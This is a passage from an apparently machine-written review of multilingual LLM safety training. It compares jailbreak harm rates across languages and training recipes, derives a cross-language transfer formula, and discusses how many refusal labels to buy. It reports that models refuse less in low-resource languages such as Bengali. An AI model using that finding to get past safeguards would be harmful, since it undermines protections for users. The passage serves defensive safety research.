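| Miao and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | AdvBench-x | 22.8% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| | MultiJail | 15.2% | 23.4% | 8.3% |

Adding translations gave a lower harm rate than English alone in all ten comparisons. English-only training was much less consistent, making Gemma far more harmful in one study and safer in the other, although both studies started from the same model. The training recipe can evidently matter as much as the choice of languages. The apparent rise for Qwen3 in the last row is doubtful, because another comparison in the same paper, over a slightly different set of languages, gives 28.1% before training instead of 15.2%.

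These comparisons don't hold the number of training examples fixed, since the translations add to the English data, but they do suggest what a developer can gain by translating the same English labels. Including translations in the target language helped further. When Zhang and colleagues left Bengali out of the training data, Llama's harm rate in Bengali fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one test set and from 72.9% to 15.2% on the other. With Bengali included, the rates were 0.6% and 6.0%.

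Miao and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for how one small training step changes the loss in another language, such as Swahili:

$$\Delta L_{\text{sw}} \approx -\eta\left(g_{\text{sw}} \cdot g_{\text{en}} + \alpha \lVert g_{\text{sw}} \rVert^2\right)$$

The gradient $g$ lists how strongly the loss in a language responds to each parameter in the shared pathway, $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is the weight of the Swahili data. The first term is the contribution of the English examples, and the second is that of the Swahili ones. With equal weights, dividing the first by the second gives a transfer coefficient for that step:

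$$t_{\text{en}\to\text{sw}} = \frac{g_{\text{sw}} \cdot g_{\text{en}}}{\lVert g_{\text{sw}} \rVert^2}$$

The coefficient is 1 when the gradients are identical, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. For transfer from Swahili to English, the denominator is $\lVert g_{\text{en}} \rVert^2$, so the coefficient can differ between the two directions of transfer. A developer could estimate it from a small sample, but it may change during training.

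The formula is less useful for predicting which languages need their own data. Miao and colleagues suggest that languages with little pre-training text, such as Nepali, may depend more on having their own data. But when they left Nepali out of Gemma's training, the Nepali harm rate on MultiJail fell from 13.7% to 2.9%. The Bengali rate fell only from 13.0% to 7.3% when Bengali was left out.

### What each account implies for buying labels

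If languages share a refusal mechanism, as Wang and colleagues argue, a developer needs few labels outside the language in which labels are cheapest. The evidence for a shared mechanism is strongest in languages where the model already refuses most harmful requests, so it applies least to the languages with the largest gaps in refusal.

If the model recognises harm but its scores have shifted, a few labels in any low-resource language might be enough. Sixty-four labels in each of six languages would total 384, or about 3% of a budget of 12,000. Setting up six teams could cost far more than the labels themselves, so it would help greatly if one language's labels could calibrate the others. The results for Gemma make this plausible, but those for Llama are a reason not to rely on it.

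If other languages are only weakly connected to the English refusal mechanism, as Oppong and colleagues believe, the developer needs some data in every language. The neuron and pathway experiments also support using data in every language, but their data were translations, so human labels might be needed mainly to check translations and cover local harms. Even LoDNA's localised prompts mostly began as English questions, so these studies provide little evidence about harms with no English counterpart.

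A developer with access to a model's activations can test which account fits a given language. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.05, so it can be distinguished from chance. If the AUC is high but the model seldom refuses, calibration is worth trying before buying many labels. If the AUC is near 0.5, the model may have seen too little text in the language, as Shen and colleagues suspected of Llama 2, and refusal labels alone may achieve little.
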